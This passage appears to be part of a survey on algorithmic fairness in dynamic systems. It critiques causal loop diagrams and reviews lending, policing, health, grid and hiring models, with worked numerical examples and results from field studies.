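In "success to the successful", two equally capable groups compete for the same resources. The group that starts with more does better, and its record then justifies giving it more resources. Lam equates this pattern with unawareness, because the lender looks only at the features X, which reflect past success.

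"Limits to success" adds a ceiling. Lam does not say what sets the ceiling, but a lender might, for example, run out of reliable applicants in group 0 and start lending to weaker ones. Their defaults would damage the group's record, and the lender would shift some loans to group 1.

"Shifting the burden" describes a quick remedy that displaces a slow one. In Lam's conference poster on the same diagram, group 1 receives fewer resources and so demands an external intervention, here affirmative action. Approvals rise at once, but some of the new borrowers default, which worsens the group's record and increases the demand for intervention. Meanwhile, the group puts less effort into raising its creditworthiness, especially if its members think the measure is biased. Lam also calls this pattern "addiction".

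Lam's short-term analysis includes only the "success to the successful" pattern. In this analysis, unawareness has a negative total effect on the disadvantaged group, and affirmative action has a total effect of zero. The long-term analysis adds the other two patterns. Limits on the advantaged group let the disadvantaged group catch up, so the total effect of unawareness rises to zero, while dependence makes the total effect of affirmative action negative.

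The last of these results is hard to reconcile with Lam's definition of affirmative action as making approval rates equal, because a lender that kept them equal would have no approval gap in any year. The long-term minus sign makes sense only if it refers to something other than approvals, such as creditworthiness, or if the lender's correction becomes too small as the underlying gap grows.

### Why the signs do not settle the question

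A path with a plus sign and a path with a minus sign can add up to a gain, a loss or nothing. A simple equation makes this concrete. It is an illustration that does not come from Lam's paper, and its values are invented. Let the gap be the difference in average creditworthiness between the groups, in points:

next gap = (1 + r − b) × gap − k

Here r is the strength of the reinforcing loops, b is the strength of the balancing loops, and k is the net benefit of a correction such as affirmative action in each period. If the correction does more harm than good, k is negative. Starting from a gap of 10 points, the gap after ten periods is:

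| | No correction (k = 0) | Helpful correction (k = 0.5) | Harmful correction (k = −0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcing loops stronger (r − b = 0.05) | 16.3 | 10.0 | 22.6 |
| Balancing loops stronger (r − b = −0.05) | 6.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

Lam's long-term conclusion assumes that b is greater than r, which unawareness needs to close the gap, and that k is negative, which makes affirmative action do worse than unawareness. Under these assumptions, the gap stays at 10 points with affirmative action because the correction adds back the half point that the balancing loops remove in every period. If k is positive instead, the correction closes the gap faster. If r is greater than b, the gap grows without end under unawareness. All six results are compatible with the signs in Lam's diagram.

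Lam also argues that the correction helps at first and harms later. Suppose k is 0.5 for five periods and −0.5 afterwards. With the stronger balancing loops, the corrected gap is smaller after five periods (5.5 points against 7.7 without a correction) but larger after ten (6.5 against 6.0), which is the reversal Lam describes. With the stronger reinforcing loops, the corrected gap is still smaller after ten periods (15.5 against 16.3), and the reversal comes only in the twelfth. A lender who compared the policies with and without the correction after ten periods would therefore reach opposite conclusions in the two cases.

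Lam's assumption that using group membership in decisions reduces people's effort to become creditworthy is open to dispute. Someone who expects a refusal whatever she does has little reason to build a credit record, and a better chance of approval might give her a reason to. If so, the minus sign on that link would become a plus, leaving the "addiction" loop with one minus sign and making it balancing. Only evidence from following people over several years could show which sign is right.

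### Feedback in a graph without cycles

Lam turns to loop diagrams because a causal graph may not contain a cycle and so, in Lam's view, cannot represent feedback. This is true of a graph with one node for each variable, but dating the variables removes the cycle, as it did for repayment and creditworthiness. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, give each variable a separate node for every date. With t for the date and U and V for noise, their basic model is

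X(0) = f(A, U(0))

D(t) = g(X(t), A, V(t))

X(t + 1) = h(X(t), D(t), A, U(t + 1))

Today's features affect today's decision, and both affect tomorrow's features.

This graph can reproduce "success to the successful". Suppose everyone in group 0 starts with a score of 55 and everyone in group 1 with 45. The lender approves applicants who score above 50, an approval raises a score by 5, and a refusal lowers it by 5. After three rounds the scores are 70 and 30, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 40.

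Keeping the graph acyclic lets an analyst use the standard methods of causal inference. Creager and colleagues used the graph with simulated lending data to estimate the profit from a new approval rule, using only records made under an older one. Their estimate was more accurate than an ordinary regression's, particularly for low cut-offs, because the old rule had seldom approved applicants with low scores and the data therefore contained few of their outcomes.

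They also added a second decision-maker, a credit bureau that raises every score below 600 to 600. More applicants from the minority group then received loans. But when the bank's cut-off for that group was below 600, the group's average score fell because many of the new borrowers defaulted. Lam warns about this kind of harm, but here it follows from stated repayment rates and penalties. Other rates and penalties could have produced a benefit.

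A loop diagram is still easier to read than a time-indexed graph, which needs fifty nodes to show five variables over ten years and leaves the reader to notice that the same pattern repeats. The loop diagram shows the pattern at once, but not how strong each link is or how long it takes to act.

This matters for Lam's proposed three-layer hierarchy. The bottom layer is association, which Lam assigns to machine learning and prediction. The middle layer is acyclic causation, for control, and the top layer is cyclic causation, for simulation. Lam presents the hierarchy as an expansion of Pearl's, which runs from observation to intervention to counterfactuals. Lam merges intervention and counterfactuals into the middle layer, although the income example showed that two models can predict the same effects for every intervention and still differ on whether a decision was counterfactually fair.

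The top layer, the causal loop diagram, is also less powerful than its position suggests, because its signs alone are not enough to run a simulation. *Compositional System Dynamics* (Li, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) describes mathematically how to derive a causal loop diagram from a more detailed diagram of the same system. The derivation loses some distinctions, so many different models share one loop diagram. Lam's top two layers differ mainly in how a modeller draws time, unlike Pearl's layers, which differ in what questions a model can answer.

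### What stocks and flows add

System dynamics simulates feedback with stock-and-flow models. A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of current borrowers. A *flow* is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock. Distinguishing the two corrects a common misreading of the plus sign, that the effect must fall whenever the cause falls. If a bank makes 150 new loans this year instead of 200, and 100 old loans end, the number of borrowers still rises, even though new loans have fallen and their link to borrowers has a plus sign.

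In the lending model of Martin and colleagues, the number of borrowers N changes as

N(t) = N(0) + ∫ (new loans − loans repaid − loans in default) dt

The integral adds up the yearly flows from the start to time t. The number of loans repaid each year is N × q / L, where N is the number of borrowers, q is the chance that a borrower repays in full, and L is the average length of a loan in years. With 1,000 borrowers, q = 0.8 and L = 5, borrowers pay off 160 loans a year. A second stock, the group's average credit score, rises with payments and falls with defaults.

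Martin and colleagues simulated two groups over 20 years. Both began with an average credit score of 550, but the chance of full repayment was 0.8 in one group and 0.6 in the other. In year 10 the lender either halved the score it required or gave people with low scores longer to repay. The two policies raised profits by almost the same amount. When the lender halved the required score, the average score kept rising in the group with better repayment and falling in the other. When the lender gave people with low scores longer to repay, average scores rose in both groups, and the gap narrowed but did not close.

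The researchers conclude that the lower cut-off put the weaker group at a disadvantage. Their graph gives little support for this, because the gap was already growing and the scores hardly differed from those in a simulation with no new policy.

The benefit of longer loans may also come partly from delaying defaults. Suppose 200 people a year take out loans, 20 percent of them eventually default, and they default at the same pace as the others pay off their loans. With five-year loans, there are 1,000 borrowers and 40 defaults a year. If the lender doubles the length of every loan, defaults drop at once to 20 a year. But borrowers now stay longer, so their number grows. After ten years there are about 1,630 borrowers and 33 defaults a year, and eventually there are 2,000 borrowers and 40 defaults a year again. A simulation that stops ten years after the change will miss part of that rise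 in defaults. Longer loans do give people more time to build a score through monthly payments, but the model also assumes that a longer loan is no more likely to fail.

A reader can find such problems because the model's equations and time limits are explicit. The modeller must also choose a *reference mode*, the system-dynamics term for a graph of how an outcome has changed over time and of the futures people hope for or fear. Martin and colleagues ask whether credit scores are the right outcome to plot, or whether borrowers' financial well-being matters more.

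### Who draws the diagram

Jay Forrester's work showed that this choice can be political. Critics of his book *Urban Dynamics*, which modelled how cities grow and decline, objected that it built in the views of Forrester and his collaborators and neglected those of city residents. Modellers responded by developing ways to build models in groups.

One of these is community-based system dynamics, in which the people who live with a problem describe its causes. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) recommends using it when a company decides what a model should predict. Product managers, analysts and engineers usually make that decision, often without writing down their causal assumptions. Community members answer the modellers' questions and also learn to draw and criticise the diagrams,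 so that they can continue without outside help. *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI* (Martin, 2023) reports that groups have begun drawing loop diagrams within two hours.

The main argument for the method rests on the example of hospital software whose designers used the cost of care as a proxy for illness. Martin and colleagues think that Black patients with experience of the health system would probably have challenged that choice. That is plausible, but nobody ran a diagramming session with such patients before the software came into use, and a comparison of costs with medical records exposed the error.

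### A health model built in monthly calls

A group that did build a model began at the Data for Black Lives conference in January 2019, where seventy people attended a workshop on system dynamics. *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2023) describes the monthly video calls that followed between September 2019 and January 2020. Each 90-minute call had three organisers and two to six participants, who worked in fields such as education, public health, environmental justice and technology. The organisers presented a loop diagram for criticism on the first call, introduced stocks and flows on the second, showed a working simulation on the third and tested policies on the fourth. Between calls, the organisers revised the model using the participants' comments.

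The organisers started by asking how accurately an algorithm detects a disease, because news coverage framed the problem that way. The participants changed the question to what share of people with the disease receive effective treatment. This brought patients' behaviour into the model, and with it their trust in medicine.

In the resulting diagram, trust leads people to seek screening and treatment, and successful treatment builds more trust, forming a reinforcing loop. In an opposing balancing loop, more screening also produces more missed diagnoses, some of those patients die, and the deaths reduce trust. The model has one stock for the memory of successful treatment and another for the memory of deaths blamed on poor care. Participants said that bad experiences stay with people longer, so the memory of deaths takes twice as long to fade. Black Americans start in the model with less trust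 and more remembered deaths, which reflects abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

The simulations ran for 20 years, with each policy starting in year 5. Raising the screening rate by 15 percent increased the share of Black Americans treated by only about 2 percent, because the algorithm kept missing cases and access to treatment did not improve. A campaign to publicise successful treatment had a similar effect on treatment over the same period but raised trust much more. Over another 20 simulated years, the campaign's effect on treatment reached about 5 percent.

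The most useful result is that the algorithm can seem to work better for the group it serves worse. In the model, the hospital learns of a missed diagnosis when the patient returns with worse symptoms, and people with little trust return less often. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black patients have the disease, and the algorithm detects 80 of the white patients and 70 of the Black patients. If 10 of the 20 missed white patients return, the hospital knows of 90 cases and calculates a detection rate of 89 percent. If only 3 of the 30 missed Black patients return, it knows of 73 cases and calculates a rate of 96 percent.

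Kuhlberg and colleagues simulated a hospital that keeps collecting training data until the algorithm seems good enough. Treatment improved more when the hospital judged the algorithm by its average performance than when it judged performance for each group separately. Judging each group separately led the hospital to stop collecting data from Black patients too early. Fairness audits are usually advised to check each group, but doing so backfires here because which outcomes are missing depends on the patient's group.

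These figures are outputs of the model, not measurements from American hospitals. The group chose no particular disease, set some values from published data and others from discussion, and left out false alarms and the quality of treatment. The second omission matters because the publicity campaign could persuade people to trust poor care. Kuhlberg and colleagues present the trust equations as one possible formulation and acknowledge that the results depend on them. Only eight people took part over the four calls, one of whom attended all of them, and the organisers did not record participants' race. The case shows that a small group can change which questions a model is built to answer. Nobody used the model to change a deployed algorithm, so the case does not show that the method makes one fairer.

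### Diagrams drawn by language models

Calls and workshops take months, and many loop diagrams are in research papers that few software developers read. *SYMBIOSIS* (Sethi, Martin and Klu, 2025) proposes a free online library of such models with an AI assistant that turns diagrams into ordinary language and descriptions into diagrams. The paper reports that when a classifier sorts the library's papers by the United Nations' development goals, 86 percent of the labels it assigns are correct (precision) and it finds 67 percent of the correct labels (recall). These figures do not measure the quality of the diagrams.

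In *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) tested how well eleven language models draw causal loop diagrams. The first task was to turn written descriptions into signed links, and the second was to follow instructions about the diagram. GPT-4.5 Preview scored highest overall, at 92.9 percent, and o1 made no mistakes on the first task. GPT-4o found every link but had trouble with plus signs when a fall in one variable causes a fall in the other, which also confuses human beginners.

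*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) used 53 tests and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected diagram exactly. The table shows three of the models.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Kimi K2.5, run on a local computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn a description into a diagram | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Obey limits, such as a maximum number of links | 15 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
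| Add to a diagram without changing the rest | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Reason about indirect or ambiguous causes | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| All tests | 89% | 83% | 77% |

Three questions are too few to rank models on causal reasoning, and developers have since released stronger models. But every model had difficulty with a description that left out a step between a cause and its effect. In the hospital case, the missing step was access to care, which connects race to spending.

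A perfect score would mean only that the diagram matches the text. A language model given Lam's account of affirmative action would be marked correct for drawing the dependence loop, whether or not such dependence exists. Schoenberg and colleagues also warn that children, older people, indigenous societies and people in places with little internet access have written few of the texts that language models learn from. An assistant can help these groups draw what they know, but if it supplies the causes itself, it may leave out the people community-based modelling was meant to include.

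### Fairness on an electricity grid

Other researchers study whole systems without drawing loops. De Winkel, Kernahan and Dobbe (2025), in *Towards a system-theoretic approach to algorithmic (un)fairness*, draw on system safety, a field that has long dealt with accidents in complex technical systems. They study the electricity grid, where algorithms help prevent local overloads and there is no settled idea of fairness. They identify three difficulties: foreseeing which outcomes would be unacceptably unfair, finding what contributes to them, and deciding who should do what to prevent them. Lam's diagram does not cover the third, since it links variables but does not show who is responsible for changing them.

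de Winkel, Lukszo and colleagues (2026), in *The power of assumptions*, followed this with a review of 52 papers that propose such algorithms. When too much power flows through a local grid, an operator may limit the output of solar panels or ask households to use less electricity. Some of the papers cut everyone's output by the same amount, and others cut it in proportion to capacity. If two homes produce 4 and 8 kilowatts and the operator must remove 6, equal cuts leave them with 1 and 5 kilowatts, while proportional cuts leave them with 2 and 4.

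The result also depends on what the designer includes in the problem. A rule based only on today's overload may choose the same household every sunny afternoon because of its position on the grid. Over a year, that household bears far more of the burden than its neighbours, but a designer who considers only single days will miss the disparity. De Winkel and colleagues want policymakers to say which injustices matter in a given place, and engineers to check their design assumptions against those risks.

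## What happens over time when decisions change people and data

A loan decision can change who applies next year, how well they can repay and what the lender learns about them. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on such effects and sorts them by which part of the data-generating process the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending | Bias it can feed |
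| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Who applies | People stop applying after repeated refusals in their group | Representation bias |
| Individual | The latent trait, W | A loan pays for training that raises the borrower's income | Historical bias |
| Feature | The recorded features, X | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | Measurement bias |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The lender sees repayment only for people it approved | Representation bias |
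| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | A high interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement bias |

Representation bias means the data contain too few people from some part of the population. Historical bias is the unequal conditions described earlier, and measurement bias is error in the features or the label. In the last row, if a high interest rate really causes a default, the label is correct about what happened and misleads only someone who wants to know whether the borrower would have repaid at an ordinary rate.

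A feedback loop can correct a bias as well as worsen it. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups, which recommends an item to anyone whose predicted interest is above one half. In the sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, and each newcomer's chance of belonging to a group equalled that group's current share of users. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the feature loop, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, but each recommendation produced new, accurate click data, and the error disappeared. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) uses the same categories and links the individual loop to the polarisation of opinions.

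Several loops can operate in the same system, and the models below differ mainly in which loops they include.

### Patrols that create the records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. The crimes officers find where they patrol then become new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn containing red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the police draw a ball to choose which area to patrol, then put it back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

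Let x be the share of red balls, and λ_A and λ_B the chances that a visit to each area finds a crime. The chance that the next ball added is red is

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

When the areas have equal crime rates, this chance is x, so the urn does not tend towards an even split. The long-run share of red balls is random and depends on the starting number of balls of each colour. In data from Oakland, California, the two areas with the most recorded drug crime had 609 and 379 incidents. An urn that starts with those numbers would settle close to 62 percent for the first area even if the areas were identical.

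Ensign and colleagues prove that when crime rates differ, the police in the urn model eventually send every patrol to the area with more crime. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10 percent of the time in area A and 11 percent in area B, so that A should get 47.6 percent of patrols. If the urn starts evenly split, the next ball added has a 47.6 percent chance of being red, which is correct. But once the share of red balls has fallen to 47.6 percent, that chance is only 45.2 percent, because fewer patrols now visit A.

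Crimes that residents report are a partial remedy, because they do not depend on where the police go. If reports have weight w in the data and officers' discoveries have weight 1 − w, the urn settles where

x = λ_A(w + (1 − w)x) / [λ_A(w + (1 − w)x) + λ_B(w + (1 − w)(1 − x))]

With equal weights, area A gets 46.4 percent of patrols, close to the correct 47.6. The error is larger when crime rates differ more. Estimates of drug use in the two Oakland areas put the correct share for the first area at 56.7 percent, but the formula gives it about 60.

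Ensign and colleagues' own correction discards some discoveries. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the police keep only 10 percent of what they discover there and 90 percent of what they discover in B. The chances of adding a red and a black ball are then x(1 − x)λ_A and x(1 − x)λ_B, so new balls arrive in proportion to crime. The researchers also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial program, by simulating a year of policing 300 times. The program's allocations varied wildly between runs until the correction was added, after which they were still noisy but centred on the correct share.

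The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they patrol. If they record offences in A that they would overlook in B, λ_A and λ_B are recording rates rather than true crime rates, and the corrected urn settles on the biased ratio. The correction removes the bias that comes from where officers go, but not label bias. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) addresses the related problem of missing outcomes in lending by proposing that lenders sometimes approve people just below the cut-off.

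### When a loan helps or harms the borrower

In the urn, decisions change only the records. In Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, they also change the borrowers. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. The expected change in score for an approved applicant with score x is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

where ρ(x) is the chance of repayment, c₊ the gain from repaying and c₋ the (negative) change from defaulting. The average change across a group is

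Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people whom the lender approves. Refusals leave scores unchanged on average.

In their main credit-score experiment, Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points, that defaulting lowers it by 150, and that a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns. The lender therefore breaks even on applicants with an 80 percent chance of repayment, and borrowers benefit on average if their chance is above two thirds. Loans to people between those two thresholds lose money for the lender on average but help the borrowers.

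In a hypothetical example, a lender receives applications from a group of 100 people. Twenty have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 30 have a 75 percent chance, and 50 have a 50 percent chance. The lender approves the safest applicants first.

| People approved | Average change in the group's score | The same, if the last 50 really have a 75 percent chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (most profitable) | +10.5 | +10.5 |
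| 50 | +16.1 | +16.1 |
| 80 | +4.9 | +21.8 |
| 100 | −2.6 | +25.5 |

A fairness constraint that raises approvals from 20 to 50 helps the group. At 80 approvals the average score still rises, but by less than under the lender's most profitable policy. At 93 approvals the average does not change, and beyond that it falls. Demographic parity might produce any of these results, since the number of approvals it requires depends on the other group's approval rate. Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity can also lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Under a mild assumption, a lender who only maximises profit never causes a decline.

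Their experiment used American credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered the average score of the Black group, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximising profit. The result depends on penalties and profits that they chose rather than estimated from borrowers' later histories.

The last column of the table shows that if the scores understate people's ability to repay, approving everyone is the best policy for the group instead of the worst. Liu and colleagues also find, more generally, that fairness constraints cause a decline in fewer cases if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group. The long-term ranking of policies and the choice between criteria in a single round therefore depend on the same disputed assumption about measurement.

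### Predictions that change outcomes

A model can also affect the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this *performative prediction*, in a paper of that name. Suppose a lender charges more interest to people with a higher predicted risk of default, p, and that the extra interest makes some of them default:

default rate = 0.10 + 0.5p

If the model first predicts a 30 percent default rate, 25 percent of borrowers default. The lender retrains the model to predict 25 percent, and 22.5 percent default. With further retraining, both figures approach 20 percent, where the prediction is correct and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. It is accurate, but half of the defaults happen only because of the extra interest.

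If extra interest is harder on group 1, perhaps because its members have less savings, 0.75 replaces 0.5 in its equation and the group's default rate settles at 40 percent. The predictions are calibrated in both groups, and an audit of the records would find a real gap of 20 points. Yet both groups would default 10 percent of the time if nobody paid extra interest.

### Can a fairer policy also be better for the lender?

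On existing data, a fairer policy usually increases the lender's loss. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether this is still true after the policy has changed the applicants. In their model, an applicant's score rises after a repayment, falls after a default, and stays the same or falls after a refusal. The lender chooses a fairness weight from 0, where it considers only its own loss, to 1, where it considers only fairness. Each policy they compare is the best available on the existing data for some fairness weight.

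The argument is that approving slightly more applicants at the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing today. Those who repay come back with higher scores and are then profitable, while those who default come back with lower scores and the lender can refuse them. Approving them therefore raises the lender's profit in the next round.

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants using the same 2003 credit-score data. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50. They defined fairness as reducing the refusal rate of whichever group had the higher one, and called this Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls.

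| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights below this were worse for both sides | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight (about 655 without a fairness goal) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 37.5 | 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | About 550 |

"Worse for both sides" means that some fairer policy gave the lender no greater loss and the worse-off group no higher refusal rate, and that one of the two was lower. The cut-off for white applicants did not change.

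The ranking reverses if fairness means equal refusal rates. The lender can then also close the gap by refusing more white applicants, and in the simulation the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700. White applicants are 88 percent of the data, so the profit lost on them outweighed the gain from Black applicants. With a 75-point reward for repaying, the lender's later loss was lowest when it put no weight on fairness.

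A more troubling result came from another simulation, in which repaying added nothing to a score and defaulting still lowered it by 150 points, so loans could only lower scores. Giving fairness a small weight made the lender more accurate in the next round, because some people it used to refuse wrongly had defaulted on their new loans, and refusing them was now correct. The improvement disappeared when the researchers measured the lender's loss by defaults and profits instead of accuracy.

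These results cover only the round after the policy takes effect and leave out what the lender loses on the first round of extra loans. A lender who cares about both rounds therefore has a weaker reason to choose the fairer policy than the table suggests. A lower refusal rate also doesn't guarantee that borrowers' scores rise. Valdrighi and colleagues note that approving people far below the break-even point can lower their scores, as in Liu and colleagues' model.

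### Splitting a gap that grows over several years

When scores diverge over several rounds, the loans themselves explain only part of the gap. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, divide the total change in a person's qualifications, V, into three parts:

V(policy) = [V(policy) − V(hybrid)] + [V(hybrid) − V(no loans)] + V(no loans)

Under the "no loans" policy, nobody gets a loan. In the hybrid, people move between scores as they would under the real policy, but each year's gain is what they would have made from their current score without a loan that year. The three terms are the policy's direct effect, its delayed effect, and what would have happened anyway.

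For example, suppose that in a year without a loan, people with low scores lose a point and people with higher scores gain one. A woman with a low score receives a loan in the first year, which raises her score by 5 points. She now has a higher score, so she gains another point in the second year without a loan. Her score rises by 6 points in total, but would have fallen by 2 if she had never received the loan, so the loan makes a difference of 8 points. The direct effect is 6 points, because she gains 5 in the first year instead of losing 1. The delayed effect is 2 points, because she gains 1 in the second year instead of losing 1. A man with the same starting score who receives no loan ends up 8 points behind her.

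Unlike Zhang and Bareinboim's direct effect, this one is the immediate effect of a decision, not of group membership.

Lear and Zhang trained lending policies in a simulated bank where credit scores also drift for reasons unrelated to loans. Some policies maximised only profit, some used earlier fairness methods, and some also penalised a gap between the groups' average gains. The policies with this penalty produced the smallest gaps. Training changed the direct part of the gap more than the delayed part, which suggests that a lender can adjust the immediate benefit of its loans more easily than what happens to people afterwards. They also tested a rule that people who would benefit equally from a loan should have equal chances of getting one. Enforcing this rule more strongly reduced the direct part further, but the rule can't be relied on to remove the gap, because the groups may differ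 in how many people stand to benefit.

### When applicants respond to earlier decisions

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) adds a sampling loop to a lending simulation. A repaid loan increases the borrower's wealth, and people apply more often if their group is richer or has recently received more approvals. The simulated population, based on American census data, has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, and the men start out wealthier. The lender uses a learning algorithm that takes the applicants' response into account. The table shows averages over ten runs.

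| What the lender pursues besides profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Growth in men's wealth divided by growth in women's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| A small gap in true-positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| A small gap in wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| A high true-positive rate for the group with the lower one | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 |
| High wealth for the poorer group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |
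| A high total of the two true-positive rates | 6.76 | 535 | 1.78 |
| High total wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 |

The equal-opportunity constraint did little to reduce the wealth gap. The lender soon reached nearly equal true-positive rates, after which the constraint had no further effect on its decisions. Men still applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person, so their wealth grew faster. A lender that directly penalised the wealth gap nearly closed it, but made about a third less profit.

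Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term fairness requires measuring outcomes instead of decisions. Their table supports this only when the lender penalises the gap between women and men. In the other two comparisons, pursuing wealth left a larger gap than pursuing true-positive rates, and women's wealth grew seven to ten times as fast as men's. The average gap of 208 is unreliable because it varied by more than 1,300 between runs. Group averages also don't show who receives loans. Under the goals based on true-positive rates, 15 to 26 percent of each group never received one, while almost everyone did under two of the three wealth goals.

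Maximising profit also appears more harmful when a simulation allows applicants to respond to lending decisions. According to Palit and colleagues, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) simulated a fixed pool of applicants and found that equal opportunity caused long-term harm to the disadvantaged group, while maximising profit did not. In Eutopia, where applicants can respond, both policies leave women far behind.

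Eutopia also assumes, perhaps more importantly, that a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so no loan can hurt her. Without the 150-point penalty in the example of 100 borrowers, approving all of them raises the average score by 49.1 points, compared with 13.5 for approving only the 20 safest. Approving everyone goes from the worst of the four policies to the best. Anyone applying Eutopia's results to real loans would first have to know what a default does to the borrower.

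### When a hiring preference removes a stereotype

The lending models mostly leave out whether people work harder to qualify when they expect to be treated fairly. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) focuses on this question. In its model, workers in two equally capable groups decide whether to pay for training. Employers cannot see who has trained, so they judge each worker by an imperfect test result and by how many people in the worker's group they believe are qualified.

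An invented example shows how a false stereotype can become true. A quarter of qualified workers clearly pass the test, three quarters of unqualified workers clearly fail it, and everyone else gets an unclear result. The employer loses three times as much on an unqualified worker as it gains on a qualified one, so it hires only people with at least a 75 percent chance of being qualified. The job is worth 100 to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly between 0 and 100 in both groups.

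Suppose employers believe that 75 percent of group 0 and 25 percent of group 1 are qualified. An unclear result then means a 90 percent chance of being qualified in group 0 but only 50 percent in group 1, so employers hire workers with unclear results if they are in group 0 and reject them if they are in group 1. In group 0, training raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 25 to 100 percent, so it is worth 75, and three quarters of the group train. In group 1, it raises the chance only from 0 to 25 percent, so a quarter train. Both beliefs prove correct, even though the groups began with the same abilities and costs.

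A rule that made employers accept unclear results from group 1 as well would break this cycle. Training would be worth 75 to them too, and three quarters of the group would train. Employers would find that group 1 members with unclear results were usually qualified, and would keep hiring them after the rule ended.

A rule that requires equal hiring rates can fail to change the behaviour that keeps a stereotype true. Employers hire 325 of every 400 people in group 0. To match this in group 1, where only 100 of 400 are qualified, they must hire all 175 people who pass the test or get an unclear result, plus 150 of the 225 who clearly fail. An unqualified worker in group 1 now has a 75 percent chance of getting the job. Training raises that chance by only 25 percentage points, so again only a quarter of the group trains. Coate and Loury call this a *patronising equilibrium*. The two groups are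 hired at equal rates, but the stereotype remains true, and the hiring gap would return as soon as the rule ended.

In this example, the bad outcome requires group 1 to be less than a sixth of the workforce. If group 1 were larger, employers would save money by hiring fewer people from group 0 instead of more unqualified people from group 1. Lam's "shifting the burden" loop includes only the bad outcome, but the same hiring rule can also lead to a good one in which three quarters of each group train. Which outcome occurs depends on what employers and workers expect.

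Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, show that identical groups can drift apart even without a stereotype. In their model, a college admits the most promising members of each generation, treats both groups alike, and makes those it admits more likely to succeed. Chance sometimes puts one group ahead. If everything else is symmetric, the lead fades on average, but it fades more slowly when college matters more, and new leads keep appearing. If the group in front also gets a slight extra advantage, for example through better contacts, a chance lead becomes permanent. In that case, equalising the groups once would not be enough, because chance could separate them again.

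### Do gains outlast a temporary preference?

Field studies can test this question, though they rarely show which loop was responsible. Executive Order 11246 required federal contractors to take affirmative action in hiring from 1965 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, compared workplaces that became subject to this requirement, or ceased to be, at different times. Five years after a workplace first came under the rule, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the rule no longer applied.

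This is hard to reconcile with a patronising equilibrium, in which the gain should disappear when the rule ends. But it does not confirm Coate and Loury's good outcome either. Miller attributes part of the persistence to better applicant screening, which employers adopted because of the rule and then kept. In the example, this would mean a test with fewer unclear results, not a change in how many people train. Some firms may also have kept their recruitment practices because they hoped for another federal contract.

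More direct evidence about stereotypes comes from the Indian state of West Bengal, which reserved the post of village council leader for women in randomly chosen villages. Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2009) found in *Powerful Women* that villagers rated their first female leader as less effective than a man, but not their second. After two terms with a reserved post, women were more likely to stand for council seats and win them. Villagers still preferred male leaders, so the quota changed their beliefs about women's competence more than their preference for men.

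University admissions in California are a less encouraging case. Proposition 209 ended racial preferences at the state's public universities in 1998, and the share of Black and Hispanic students at the most selective campuses fell sharply. The earlier preferences had not removed the need for preferences, probably in part because universities admit students based on their school records, and preferences in admissions do little to improve the schools.

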